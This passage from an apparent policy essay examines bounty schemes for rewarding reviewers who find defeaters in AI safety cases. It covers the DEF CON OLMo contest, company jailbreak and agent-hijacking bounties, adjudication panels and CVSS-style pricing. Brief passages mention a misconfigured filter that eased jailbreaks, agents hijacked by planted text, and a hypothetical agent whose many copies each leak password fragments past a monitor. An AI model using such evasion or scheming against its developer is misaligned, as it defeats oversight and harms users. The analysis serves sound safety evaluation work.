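A safety case would give participants fewer easy omissions to find. McGregor and colleagues distinguish two ways of documenting a model. A developer can allow every use except those it has found to be unsafe, as in the OLMo card, or it can list the uses it supports and treat all others as unsupported. They observe that safety cases are closer to the second. If a safety case for OLMo had covered only summarising news articles, for example, the legal advice would have been outside its scope and the policy researcher would have earned nothing. Developers can still claim too much in a safety case. Reviewers of DeepMind's case objected that its top claim covered more than scheming. Paying for such findings would give developers a reason to narrow their claims, which is mostly good, though a claim can become too narrow to be useful.

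The contest also uncovered a fault that no participant could have described, because participants saw only that their attacks worked and finding the cause required inside knowledge. While processing reports, the panel discovered that the organisers had connected WildGuard to OLMo in a more permissive way than expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the software passed the request to OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, instead of sending a fixed refusal. OLMo did not always follow those instructions, which made jailbreaks easier. This resembles the replaced monitor in the coding agent example, where the evidence concerned a different system from the one in use.

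Judging the 200 reports took a lot of work, which McGregor and colleagues compare to doing a small peer review for each one. They sent most reports back after quick checks, usually because the participant had given an example of a known kind of failure without showing that it was systematic. They also ran a kind of help desk, with volunteers who took the participants' side in discussions, and consulted legal experts on some decisions. A defeater of a safety case would usually take longer to judge than a set of prompts and answers.

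The success rate doesn't indicate what reviewers would find in a real safety case, because the organisers wrote the card to be wrong. The two-day limit also favoured flaws that a person could demonstrate by typing prompts, whereas DeepMind's reviewers worked part-time for three months. The judges came from the developer's side. In Las Vegas they had little reason to reject claims, since the prize money was already set aside and they wanted people to find flaws. A company with a release waiting on its safety case would have more reason to reject them.

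The biggest difference may be that a model card contains little argument. Participants could show that a claim was false or that a warning was missing, but they had few inferences to attack. None of the successful reports that McGregor and colleagues describe resembles the complaint that ten minutes is long enough for an agent to steal a password. The contest is decent evidence that people can substantiate rebutting defeaters for money at short notice, but hardly any evidence about undercutting defeaters.

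### The proposal for flaw bounties

In 2025, a group of 34 authors proposed making reports like these routine. They want AI developers to offer "flaw bounties" that cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security, and to promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules in good faith. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarises the proposal. Longpre also co-wrote the paper on the DEF CON contest.

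Researchers would fill in a standard AI Flaw Report that identifies the system and the time, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names the policies that the flaw violates. If the flaw is in a model's output, researchers should also report how often relevant prompts produce the bad output, as the judges at DEF CON taught. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass reports on to every affected company, because a flaw in one model often exists in others.

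With small changes, the form would work for defeaters. The reviewer would name a node of the safety case instead of a policy, and give the versions of both the document and the model. The coordination centre could also be useful, since developers may borrow from one another's arguments. If a second company had copied DeepMind's analogy between models and employees, it would want to know that reviewers had found no evidence for it. But the group designed the form for flaws in systems, and reporting how often a flaw occurs means little when the flaw is an invalid inference.

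### What AI companies pay for in late 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI moved some way towards a broader bounty by opening a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that are not ordinary security flaws. Under its published terms (OpenAI, 2026), researchers can earn a reward by showing that text planted by an attacker can hijack someone's AI agent and make it do harm or leak private information, provided the attack works at least half of the time. The programme also covers other plausible and material harm by agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways around its account controls, but not jailbreaks. The announcement gives no amounts, but Quinn, writing for the news site Digit, reported a maximum of $7,500.

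Few people seem to have been paid much. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, reports that OpenAI had rewarded only six findings at the time of writing and that recent awards averaged $250, the minimum. The post presents the 50% threshold as a condition for all findings and objects that a vulnerability can do substantial damage even if it works only once. OpenAI's announcement applies the threshold only to hijacked agents, but the objection has merit there. If a safety case claimed that attackers could hijack an agent no more than once in a thousand attempts, an attack that worked one time in ten would disprove the claim and still fall below the threshold. The DEF CON judges used a better test for a safety case when they compared a failure rate with the claims in the documentation.

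OpenAI pays more for jailbreaks in biology, through a private programme. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards to $50,000, for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. It may also give smaller awards for partial success. Researchers have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The April terms, in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), defined a universal jailbreak as a single prompt that obtained answers to all five test questions in a fresh chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI's largest rewards are for conventional security flaws, and reach $100,000 for exceptional findings and $172,000 with bonuses, as Pogorelec reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

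Anthropic's programme is similar to OpenAI's private one. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Researchers apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and receive a set of harmful biological questions. Anthropic sets no minimum success rate but wants a technique that works reliably across many questions, and it pays more for more detailed and accurate answers. In an earlier challenge with 339 participants, four teams earned $55,000 between them, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Only one team had a clearly universal jailbreak. Anthropic also invites reports of jailbreaks that unlock the hacking abilities of its Fable 5 model, but mentions no reward for these.

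Google announced a separate bounty for its AI products in October 2025, with a top reward of $20,000. By then, it had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. According to the forum post, the findings that earn most include hijacked agents and leaks of users' data, and the amount also depends on how important the product is. Google does not pay for jailbreaks or alignment issues. In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Google explained that a jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, and that it is hard to tell when two jailbreaks are the same. It may be just as hard to tell when two defeaters are the same.

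### A broken safeguard and a bad argument

These programmes all pay researchers for making a product or safeguard fail, so hardly any of the findings discussed so far would qualify. A reviewer who pointed out that a company's tests were nearly all alike, as DeepMind's awareness tests were, would expose a weakness in the evidence but wouldn't show that any product misbehaves. In the coding agent example, the reviewer who noticed that ten minutes is long enough to steal a password would have to build an attack that steals one in that time. A programme like OpenAI's might then pay for the attack, but nobody would have to pay for the discovery of the fault in the argument or correct it.

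The two kinds of finding overlap. If a safety case claims that no one can get past a filter, a universal jailbreak is a rebutting defeater of that claim. Anthropic ran one of its earlier bounties on filters it was developing to meet its own safety standard for more capable models, so it was in effect paying people to attack one claim in a safety case. But the company chose the claim and paid only for attacks on it, not for reasons to doubt that a working filter would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

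A bounty that nobody wins can also become evidence in the developer's favour. SecurityWeek reported that when Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, the company said outsiders had spent over 1,000 hours on a bounty without finding a universal jailbreak. By the start of July, according to Quartz (2026), Anthropic had redeployed the model after an incident that it said had shown that the industry has no consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks. A reviewer could have questioned the inference from the bounty result at launch, because a thousand hours may be too few, the participants may have been less skilled than real attackers, and a jailbreak can do damage without being universal. The bounty offered no prize for these objections, which are undercutting defeaters.

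Among these companies' current terms, the closest match to the DEF CON rule is in Anthropic's May 2026 policy for its public security bounty. Anthropic may, at its discretion, pay $100 for a report that leads it to update its documentation to describe a security risk. The policy excludes problems with the content of model outputs, and the payment is a fifth of what the DEF CON judges paid for a change to the model card.

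## Who decides whether a claimed defeater is substantiated?

Safety engineers and bounty judges put the burden of proof on opposite sides. In the software for the method of Bloomfield and colleagues, each step of an argument counts as sound until somebody attaches a defeater to it. The developer then bears the burden, however vague the doubt. Code4rena's *Submission guidelines*, for contests in which researchers looked for flaws in financial software, instead put the burden on the person reporting the flaw, and the burden rose with the value of the finding. Proof was insufficient if the judge had to do any more research or coding to check it.

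Suppose a reviewer of the fictional coding agent asks whether ten minutes is long enough to steal a password, but says nothing more. In eliminative argumentation, the company must answer the question. Under Code4rena's *Judging criteria*, the reviewer would have earned nothing, and the insufficient report would have counted against their reliability score.

Both rules make sense because they guard against different mistakes. Wrongly dismissing a doubt about safety risks an accident, while paying for an unproved report wastes the fee and invites many more like it. A small calculation with invented figures shows how far apart the two thresholds can be. Let p be the probability that a defeater is correct.

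- Paying: if a wrong payment costs the scheme a and a wrong refusal costs it b, it should pay when p is greater than a/(a + b). If the two mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 50%.
- Investigating: if an investigation costs $20,000 and overlooking a real fault would cost $20 million, the developer should investigate when p is greater than 20,000/20,020,000, or about 0.1%.

A payment scheme needs its own standard of proof, and a refusal to pay must not count as a refutation. A doubt with a 30% chance of being right is too weak to pay for, but the safety argument still has to address it. Code4rena drew a similar distinction when it told judges that a report could be technically valid and still insufficient. A developer will be tempted to write in its next safety case that reviewers submitted 80 defeaters and the adjudicator upheld only three. Some of the other 77 may be wrong, but the rest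 are only unproved and should stay open until somebody answers them.

### What a reviewer might have to show

Claims about reasoning are the hardest to judge. Suppose the company adds an argument to its safety case that its monitoring will catch an agent that breaks the rules because it has always caught employees who did. A reviewer objects that employees act alone and have jobs to lose, whereas the agent has no job to lose and runs as hundreds of copies at once. No experiment can demonstrate this gap in the argument. Even if the monitoring caught every misbehaving agent in a test, the argument from employees would be as weak as before, though its conclusion might be true. DeepMind's safety case relied on a similar analogy. A scheme could apply at least four standards to the reviewer's objection.

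The lowest standard would be that the challenge is well formed. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) surveyed 46 papers and drew up sixteen criteria for documenting a defeater, including that the person raising it should give a rationale, state the assumptions behind it, define the conditions in which it applies and identify the part of the system it affects. They argue that a clear rationale keeps out frivolous challenges, and they cite John Rushby, one of Bloomfield's co-authors, for the view that nobody can falsify a challenge without a defined scope. They designed the cards for record-keeping, not payment, and tried them on only two safety cases. The objection to the employee analogy would easily meet this standard, but so would many fluent challenges with no merit. The standard is useful for deciding which claims to read, but too low for deciding which to pay for.

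A scheme could instead demand a demonstrated counterexample. In contests on code for Ethereum-compatible blockchains, Code4rena normally required a working demonstration of every high- or medium-risk flaw, unless the researcher had a good enough track record. Version records showing that the monitor was replaced are roughly equivalent to such a demonstration. For the employee analogy, a reviewer can at best describe a situation in which the premise is true and the conclusion false. For example, the monitor may have caught every dishonest employee but miss three hundred copies of the agent that each leak a harmless-looking fragment of a password. This shows that the premise doesn't guarantee the conclusion, but the same is true of almost every inference in a safety case. The dispute then becomes whether the situation is credible enough to matter, and Goodenough and colleagues also had to rely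 on judgement to decide that.

A strict demand for counterexamples would probably exclude most conceptual findings. Sherlock, another company that ran such contests, explicitly excluded some of these findings. Its *Criteria for Issue Validity* excluded poor design decisions that lost nobody any money and problems that depended on a future change to the code. An AI developer with similar rules could call the employee analogy a design decision and pay nothing.

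Another possible standard is that the defeater survives the developer's rebuttal. The developer gets a fixed time to reply, and the adjudicator decides whether the reply answers the doubt. This works for the employee analogy if the adjudicator judges the safety case as it stood when the reviewer submitted the defeater. Otherwise, the developer could reply with new test results showing that the monitor catches agents reliably. That would be a good reply to the worry about safety, but it would replace the analogy instead of defending it. If the developer needs new evidence to answer the defeater, the original case had a real gap and the scheme should pay the reviewer.

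The DEF CON judges used a fourth standard, which was whether the developer changed the document. A change is easy to verify, but the developer decides whether and when to make it. A company could reject a reviewer's objection to an analogy in March and quietly delete the analogy in June.

Surviving rebuttal seems the best general standard, because it is the only one of the four that can reward a sound conceptual objection without also rewarding one that is merely well written. The other three can support it. Every submission would have to be a well-formed challenge, and a demonstrated counterexample would be enough to win but not required. If the developer rejected a defeater and then changed the disputed node within, say, six months, it would have to pay the reviewer unless it could show another reason for the change. Code4rena's test of insufficient proof also needs adapting, because a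 judge always has to think an argument through. A fair version would require that the adjudicator can decide from the submission, the safety case and the developer's reply, without further investigation.

### The case for letting the developer judge

In an ordinary bug bounty, the company that made the software confirms the flaw and pays for it. Doing the same with safety cases has several advantages. The developer knows its system best. At DEF CON, only people with inside knowledge could discover that the organisers had connected the safety filter in an unexpectedly permissive way. The developer can also check a claim against its private logs without disclosing them, and it would have to investigate a serious defeater anyway.

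Developers can also judge quickly. *AI Safety Bounties*, a Rethink Priorities report from the first half of 2023, describes a contest in which OpenAI invited feedback on problematic ChatGPT outputs. The contest drew 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes of $500 in credit. Staff spent about two days setting the criteria and a few more judging. One researcher thought none of the entries had taught OpenAI much, and mainly blamed the contest's setup. A developer that wants good reviewers to return also has some reason to treat them fairly.

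The case against letting the developer decide is that nobody else can check its decision. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, argue that a vendor should not have sole authority to recognise a flaw, especially when only the vendor can verify that it exists. They point out that a vendor could reject a valid report on statistical grounds that no outsider can examine. In ordinary software security, a researcher whose report is wrongly rejected can publish it, and other people can reproduce the flaw. A reviewer who has seen confidential evidence under a non-disclosure agreement cannot do this. Even when a reviewer is free to publish, an objection to the employee analogy is an opinion that readers cannot test by reproducing a flaw.

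The people inside the company who are best placed to judge a defeater are often the ones who wrote the argument, and they wrote it because they found it convincing. They could sincerely reject a good objection, which may be a bigger danger than dishonesty.

Developers should therefore make the first decision on a claimed defeater but not have the final say. Code4rena had an arrangement like this for its bounties, which were separate from its contests. According to an older copy of its rules, the company offering the bounty normally judged each report and had to explain its decision in writing within seven days. A researcher who disagreed could appeal to judges Code4rena chose.

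### Panels, regulators, peers and machines

Cattell and colleagues propose a similar sequence for AI flaws. The vendor checks that the examples support the report, then decides whether they violate the model's documented purpose and limits. The reporter can appeal any rejection to an independent panel. The panel can ask for the vendor's supporting data and, if it is too sensitive for the reporter to see, review it privately and settle the dispute. If the data doesn't refute the report, the panel can recognise the flaw over the vendor's objection. The DEF CON contest was meant to try out this framework, but the people who decided its awards came from the developer's side.

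Private review is the most valuable part of the proposal for safety cases, because so much of the evidence is confidential. Two other parts would transfer less well. Cattell and colleagues expect the panel's workload to be light, because reporters and vendors settle the vast majority of ordinary security reports between themselves. More safety-case disputes would reach the panel, because a developer and a reviewer can disagree about an analogy indefinitely, whereas a vendor and a researcher can both run the code. Cattell and colleagues also suggest that the panel might not recognise an error that is within industry standards. That is reasonable for a model's error rate, but in a safety case it would excuse any weakness that every developer shares, such as the lack of a method for showing very high reliability by testing a system from the outside.

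Rethink Priorities recommended a less independent panel, organised by an AI company, whose experts would use broad criteria such as whether an issue is worth spending resources to solve. It estimated that a trial would need $50,000 in prizes and about six weeks of staff time. It ranked this option below a bounty with precise criteria set by outside evaluators, mainly because uncertain criteria put off the most capable participants, who may not risk a month's work on a panel's judgment.

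As a remedy, Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR AI, suggested to the report's author that participants first describe the issue they hope to demonstrate, and that the organisers then quote a prize for doing so. This would suit conceptual defeaters well. A reviewer could send the panel a page on the employee analogy and ask whether a full argument along those lines would qualify. The panel would have to keep these proposals from the developer for a while, or the developer could repair the safety case before the reviewer had finished.

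A regulator could judge claims instead, or appoint an evaluator to do it. Rethink Priorities thought that governments might win more trust from AI companies than independent organisations could, and that governments have a better mandate to decide how much risk is acceptable, but expected governments to have less expertise. If a regulator's decision to uphold a defeater amounted to an official finding that the safety case was defective, the developer would use lawyers to contest even a $2,000 award. A regulator that had already accepted the safety case would also be reviewing its own decision.

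Sherlock paid other researchers to judge findings, setting aside about 8% of each contest's prize money for them. Anyone with enough reputation points could vote on whether a finding was valid. Voters gained money and points if they sided with the eventual outcome, and lost points if they voted against it. Peers cost little and know the subject. But a voter in such a system does best by predicting what the other judges will decide, which may not be the right answer, and the two are most likely to differ when an objection is conceptual and unusual. Peers who compete for the same prize money also gain when a rival's finding is rejected, and a developer could hardly show confidential evidence to all of them.

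Finally, an AI model could judge. In August 2026, Sherlock launched Audit Engine, a service in which AI systems and human researchers examine the same code, and Sherlock's own AI judging system validates their findings and merges duplicates. Its "Invalid but Interesting" category, for useful analysis that falls short of a valid finding, is close to the refuted doubt that deserves a small fee. Sherlock's announcement doesn't include an error rate for the AI judge. An AI judge could read confidential records without passing them to a rival company, and could assess every claim promptly. But it should not be the model that the safety case is about, or a closely related model. If the question is whether a model is secretly working against its developer, there is little reason to trust that model's assessment of the evidence.

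The table compares the five on the points that matter most. The entries are judgements, not measurements.

| Adjudicator | Knowledge | Access to confidential evidence | Conflict of interest | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Best on the system, weaker on its own blind spots | Full | Severe | Low |
| Neutral panel | Good if well chosen | Possible under agreement | Small if its fee doesn't depend on the result | High |
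| Regulator or its evaluator | Uneven | Good if the law provides for it | Small, unless it approved the case | High |
| Peers | Good on the field, poor on the system | Very limited | Moderate, as they may be rivals | Low |
| AI model | Broad, reliability on such arguments unknown | Possible | Severe if it judges itself | Very low |

None of these options is good on every count, but having the developer answer first and a neutral panel make the final decision would address most of the weaknesses. The developer would pay the panel a fixed fee in advance, whatever the panel decided. If the developer missed the deadline for its answer, the reviewer would win by default, because otherwise the easiest way for the developer to resist a claim would be to delay.

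### How audit contests judged findings

The most detailed rules for judging paid findings come from contests to audit smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. A company put up a prize pool, sometimes a large one, and opened its code to outside researchers for a few weeks. The Ethereum Foundation's *Fusaka $2,000,000 Audit Contest!* (2025) announced a four-week contest on Sherlock to examine an upgrade to the Ethereum network.

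An average Code4rena contest drew more than a hundred researchers, and a single judge decided whether each finding was valid, how severe it was and whether the report was good enough. The company that owned the code could comment but not decide. Judges could enter the contests they judged, but they and any team they were on had to give up any award. Senior Code4rena staff oversaw the judges, and researchers were forbidden to contact judges privately.

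Sherlock divided the work differently. Sherlock's *Judging* sets out four phases:

1. Researchers with enough reputation points vote on every finding. They get one day for each hundred findings, and at least two days in all.
2. A lead judge decides the controversial ones and explains each decision in writing.
3. Researchers have 24 hours to challenge the preliminary results.
4. The lead judge reviews the challenges and makes the final decisions. A judge from Sherlock's staff intervenes only if a decision is clearly wrong.

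The timetable comes to about twelve days for a contest with 500 findings, 50 of them controversial. According to Sherlock's *Lead Judge*, the controversial share was typically between 1% and 10%. The lead judge could override the published guidelines in exceptional cases, but had to state which guideline applied, what result it would have given and why it was unsuitable. An adjudicator of defeaters would need to override guidelines more often, and would need the same duty to explain each override.

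These rules are already falling out of use. Code4rena announced in May 2026 that it was closing, and another security company, Immunefi, took on its clients and researchers, as ThreatCluster's *Immunefi Takes Over Code4rena's Bug Bounty Clients Amid Shutdown* reported. In August, Sherlock said that Audit Engine would run alongside its contests, but by October its documentation listed the contests as deprecated and replaced by Audit Engine. So a scheme for defeaters couldn't simply hire either platform to run a contest of the old kind. This isn't much evidence that the judging was bad, since a company can drop a product for many reasons.

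### Appeals

Both companies limited appeals. Code4rena's *Post-judging QA (PJQA)* rules, which applied from January 2026, gave researchers 48 hours to comment on preliminary decisions. Researchers could normally comment only on their own findings, and the number of comments allowed depended on their reliability score. They could elaborate on their original evidence but not add to it. If the judge replied, they could answer a question or correct a factual error, but they could lose the right to comment if they argued further.

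The ban on new evidence works for code, because both sides have the code from the start. In a dispute over a safety case, the developer may first reveal a confidential record in its rebuttal. A reviewer who couldn't respond would lose to evidence that nobody had tested. The fair rule would let either side answer new material but not introduce a new defeater on appeal. If the reviewer isn't allowed to see the record, a panel member should be assigned to question it on the reviewer's behalf.

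To discourage unnecessary appeals, Sherlock's judging rules also deducted two reputation points for each one, even when the researcher turned out to be right. Sherlock's *How it Works for Protocols* describes a version in which researchers staked USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar.

Refunding the fee for successful appeals hardly affects which appeals are worth making. Suppose the disputed award is $5,000 and an appeal costs $500. If the scheme always keeps the $500, an appeal is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 500/5,000, or 10%. If the scheme refunds successful appeals, the threshold is 500/5,500, or about 9%. A refundable stake seems the better choice because it deters hopeless appeals almost as well without charging people who turn out to be right. A $500 stake would still exclude some students and independent researchers. Staking reputation instead avoids that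 problem, but newcomers have no reputation to stake. A scheme could let reviewers choose between staking money and reputation, or give each of them one free appeal.

Developers should also be able to appeal on the same terms, but with a much larger stake, because a $500 stake would not deter a company with a release waiting.

Sherlock told its judges not to treat past decisions as authoritative. That stopped them from repeating old mistakes, but it also made results harder to predict. Gohar and colleagues want safety engineers to preserve the whole exchange of challenge and reply because they think rejected arguments can be as informative as accepted ones. A panel could publish its reasons, with confidential details removed, without binding itself to follow them in later cases. This would help the next reviewer decide whether an objection is worth pursuing.

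### How often would two panels agree?

Nobody appears to have measured how often independent judges agree about defeaters of an AI safety case. The closest good evidence is only a proxy, and it comes from academic peer review. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has twice sent a sample of submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about whether to accept roughly a quarter of 166 papers in 2014 and 23% of 882 papers in 2021. Beygelzimer and colleagues estimated from the 2021 experiment that about half of the accepted papers would change if the conference ran its review again.

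These two figures are compatible because most papers are rejected. If each committee accepts 25% of papers and they disagree about 23%, then both accept 13.5%, and each accepts another 11.5% that the other rejects. A paper accepted by one committee would therefore have a 54% chance with the other. Two committees that each accepted 25% of papers at random would disagree about 37.5%, so the reviewers agreed more often than chance would predict, but not by a wide margin.

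Adjudicating defeaters would be easier in some ways than reviewing conference papers. Conference reviewers compare the overall merit of papers competing for limited space, while an adjudicator decides whether a single objection to one node survives the reply. Two panels would almost certainly agree about the replaced monitor once they had seen the version records, but they might well disagree about the employee analogy. If they disagreed as often as the NeurIPS committees, a reviewer with a good conceptual objection would have roughly even odds of being paid for weeks of work, and many reviewers would stick to objections that are easy to verify, such as mismatched version numbers.

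A scheme could test how consistently panels judge claims by sending every tenth claim to a second panel and publishing how often the two agreed. It could also pay the reviewer if either panel upheld the claim. This would pay for some weak defeaters, but unusual ones would be less likely to go unpaid, and the scheme could afford it because the sample would be small.

### The cost of judging and the flood of AI-written reports

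Judging can easily cost more than the payments for findings. In Sherlock's contests, the 8% set aside for judges came to about $4,000 on a prize pool of $50,000, or $8 a report if the contest drew 500 reports. Sherlock expected its dedicated judges to get through about 100 findings a day, or one every five minutes. An objection to a safety case would take much longer to judge. If an expert needed three hours and charged $150 an hour, each claim would cost $450 to judge, and a hundred claims would cost $45,000, before paying any reviewers. These figures are illustrative, but three hours is not excessive for reading an argument, an objection and a reply.

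The cost of finding each substantiated defeater is the cost of judging one claim divided by the share of claims that succeed. At $450 a claim, it is $3,000 if 15% succeed and $9,000 if 5% do. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used free program for transferring data, reported a similar fall in the share of security reports that proved genuine. It dropped from more than 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025, as people sent in large numbers of worthless reports written with AI. The project's bounty had been productive, paying more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, but the project ended it at the end of January 2026. GitHub, which has far more staff than curl, restructured its own bounty six months later for similar reasons.

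A scheme for defeaters would be more exposed to bogus submissions than either. A judge can discard many bogus reports about code because the demonstration doesn't run, but a defeater has no demonstration to run. The worst defeaters would also look much like the best, with a named node, a plausible rationale and a tidy scope.

AI systems also find real faults, so banning them would be a mistake. In a trial of Audit Engine with more than 200 participants and systems, Sherlock found that AI auditors were among the best at covering the full set of flaws, although no single approach came close to finding them all. Code4rena strongly discouraged reports written by language models and demanded more proof from anyone who relied on automated tools. Judges could mark all of a researcher's reports as spam if several in one contest were poor. Code4rena itself also ran an AI auditing tool, V12, on the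 code, usually published the results within the first two days, and paid nothing for anything on that list.

An AI developer could copy that last idea at little expense. Before inviting reviewers, it would have several models look for flaws in the safety case, then publish every objection they raised along with its own answers. Reviewers would earn nothing for submitting an objection already published, and the developer would have to deal with the obvious ones before paying anyone to raise them. The rules would have to require proper answers, because otherwise the developer could publish ten thousand machine-written objections, answer none, and leave human reviewers with nothing new to find.

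A refundable deposit would deal with much of the rest. At $50 a claim, someone submitting 200 machine-written guesses would have $10,000 at risk, while a careful reviewer with three good objections would have $150. The scheme would return the deposit for any claim made in good faith, even if it was refuted, and keep it only for spam. An AI model could sort the claims first, with a person reading every claim it proposed to reject for lack of merit until its error rate was known. This would cost more than full automation, but the person could catch new kinds of objection, which a model trained on past decisions would be most likely to discard.

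## How could the severity of a defeater be scored and priced?

After accepting a defeater, an adjudicator must decide how much it is worth. Nobody appears to have published a price list for defeaters. Software security has a standard scale for rating flaws from 0 to 10, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The DEF CON rubric was a crude version of it. *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, published by FIRST, an international association of security response teams, specifies version 4.0.

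### How a software flaw gets its score

The person rating a flaw never picks the number directly. They answer multiple-choice questions, which FIRST calls metrics, in four groups.

- Base metrics describe the flaw itself. Five cover how easily somebody could exploit it. Six cover the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, in the vulnerable system and in any others the attack reaches.
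- The one Threat metric records whether attackers are already using the flaw or have a published demonstration to copy.
- Environmental metrics let an organisation adjust the answers to its own circumstances, for example because the affected server has no connection to the internet.
- Supplemental metrics record other useful facts, such as how much work it takes to respond, and never change the score.

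Only the Base metrics are compulsory. If a scorer leaves a Threat metric or a question about how much the organisation needs the system blank, it counts as the worst case.

The first three groups allow about 15 million combinations of answers. FIRST sorted these into 270 sets of roughly equal severity, called MacroVectors, and asked experts to compare examples from different sets. It used the comparisons to rank the sets and spread the ranking over the scale.

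An online guide, *v3.1 vs v4.0*, gives the answers for a flaw in Confluence, a program for company wikis. FIRST's rules turn those answers into a score as follows.

1. The attack works over a network, is simple, and needs no special conditions, no account and no help from a user. It does high damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability in Confluence, and none to other systems. The rater writes each answer as a few letters, such as AV:N for an attack over a network, and the eleven answers together make up the flaw's vector.
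2. The rater converts the answers into six digits, where 0 is the worst level. Five of the digits are 0, two of them only because blank answers count as the worst case. The fourth digit, for damage to other systems, is 2. The MacroVector is therefore 000200.
3. A lookup table gives the score of the worst flaw in that set, which is 9.3.
4. A flaw milder than the worst in its set loses a fraction of a point. The Confluence flaw is milder in one respect, because the worst flaw in the set does slight damage to other systems. But there is no lower level for that digit, so the rules ignore the difference and the score stays at 9.3.

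The deduction in step 4 is usually small. For each group of metrics, the rater takes the gap between the score of the flaw's set and that of the next set down, and multiplies it by the fraction of the way down the set that the flaw lies, measured from the worst flaw. The deduction is the average of these results over the groups. If one group had a gap of 0.8 points with the flaw halfway down, and the other four groups contributed nothing, the deduction would be 0.4/5, or 0.08 points.

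### From scores to prices

FIRST divides the scale into four bands above zero, and the Confluence flaw is in the top one. A bounty programme can publish a price for each band, so researchers know roughly how much they would be paid. The prices below are invented.

| Band | CVSS score | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1–3.9 | $200 |
| Medium | 4.0–6.9 | $1,000 |
| High | 7.0–8.9 | $5,000 |
| Critical | 9.0–10.0 | $20,000 |

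The prices rise much faster than the scores, as they do in practice. The OpenAI bounties mentioned above range from $250 to $100,000, a factor of 400. Steep prices encourage researchers to look for serious flaws, but they also mean that a small change in score near a boundary can greatly change the payment. On the invented list, raising a flaw's score from 8.9 to 9.0 adds $15,000, although raising it from 7.0 to 8.9 adds nothing.

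### Raters disagree, even with themselves

In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users and asked 59 of them to rate flaws again nine months later. Of those 59 people, 68% gave a different severity the second time, which doesn't mean that 68% of the ratings changed. While 85% of the evaluators considered CVSS inconsistent, 80% of participants found it useful. The study predates CVSS 4.0.

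Professionals also disagree with each other. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) compares its analysts' answers with those of the organisations that first rated each flaw. In NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Trend Micro, Inc* (2025), the answers for one flaw match on seven of eight metrics. Trend Micro, a security company, had answered that an attacker needed low-level privileges, but the NVD analyst found that none were needed. In NVD's *CVSS v4.0 Statistics for VulDB* (2024), the answers for another flaw match on eight of eleven metrics. A security team can tolerate these differences when deciding what to repair first, but they are harder to accept when one answer could move a flaw across a boundary that changes the payment by $15,000.

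Another criticism is that version 3.1 gave categories such as "network" and "physical" numerical weights and multiplied the weights, even though the categories are only ordered, with no measured distance between them. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* reproduces the formula, in which exploitability is 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction. Network access had a weight of 0.85 and physical access 0.2, so network access counted as just over four times as bad, a ratio that the categories themselves don't justify.

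In 2022 NIST, the US standards agency, tested whether this mattered by comparing the scores with the recorded opinions of the experts who maintain CVSS. The scores were on average 0.13 points from the nearest scale that fully matched those opinions, compared with FIRST's own tolerance of 0.5 points. The formula reproduced the experts' opinions well, but NIST couldn't tell from this comparison whether those opinions match the damage flaws actually do.

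Version 4.0 improves the scoring by relying on the experts' ranking instead of multiplied weights, but a ranking doesn't show how much worse one flaw is than another. Paying $1,000 a point would wrongly assume that a flaw that scores 8 is twice as bad as one that scores 4.

Finally, the CVSS Base score measures severity rather than risk, as FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) warns, but people often read CVSS scores as measures of risk. The Base score describes the worst case regardless of where the system runs, so a flaw scores the same on an unused test machine as in a hospital. It also leaves out danger to life. A rater can record that a flaw could injure or kill people, but this affects the score only through the Environmental metrics. A scale for AI safety arguments would almost certainly have to include danger to life.

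### Deciding without a number

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the arithmetic with a decision tree that leads from a few questions to an action. It comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the same Software Engineering Institute that produced the 2012 report on eliminative argumentation. In the version for CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, the questions are whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, whether it gives them partial or total control, and how much essential services and public well-being depend on the system. The four possible outcomes range from "Track" (monitor the flaw) to "Act" (repair it as soon as possible). The outcome is "Act" if attackers are already exploiting a flaw, can automate the attack and gain total control of a system on which many people depend.

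Software suppliers and the organisations that run the software use different trees because they make different decisions. Anyone who disputes a result can see which answer produced it. But each answer is still a judgement, so people can still disagree. With only four outcomes, changing a single answer can also make a large difference to the result.

CERT/CC has also rebuilt CVSS 4.0 in this style. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4* uses a series of tables to convert the metrics into a severity band, without a numerical score. A payment scheme that sets one price per band could do the same, because it needs only the band.

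### What makes one defeater worse than another

Few of the CVSS questions make sense for a defeater. Those about attack vector and required privileges, for example, don't apply to an invalid inference. CVSS also separates questions about the flaw from questions about its surroundings, and it uses fixed questions instead of an overall impression. Both of these practices carry over better.

Safety engineers already record the severity of defeaters, but they have no agreed scale. Gohar and colleagues designed cards with a severity field, which covers how badly the defeater damages the reasoning, what the consequences are, and whether the weakness is probable or only theoretical. They suggest several ways to score these three factors but don't choose one.

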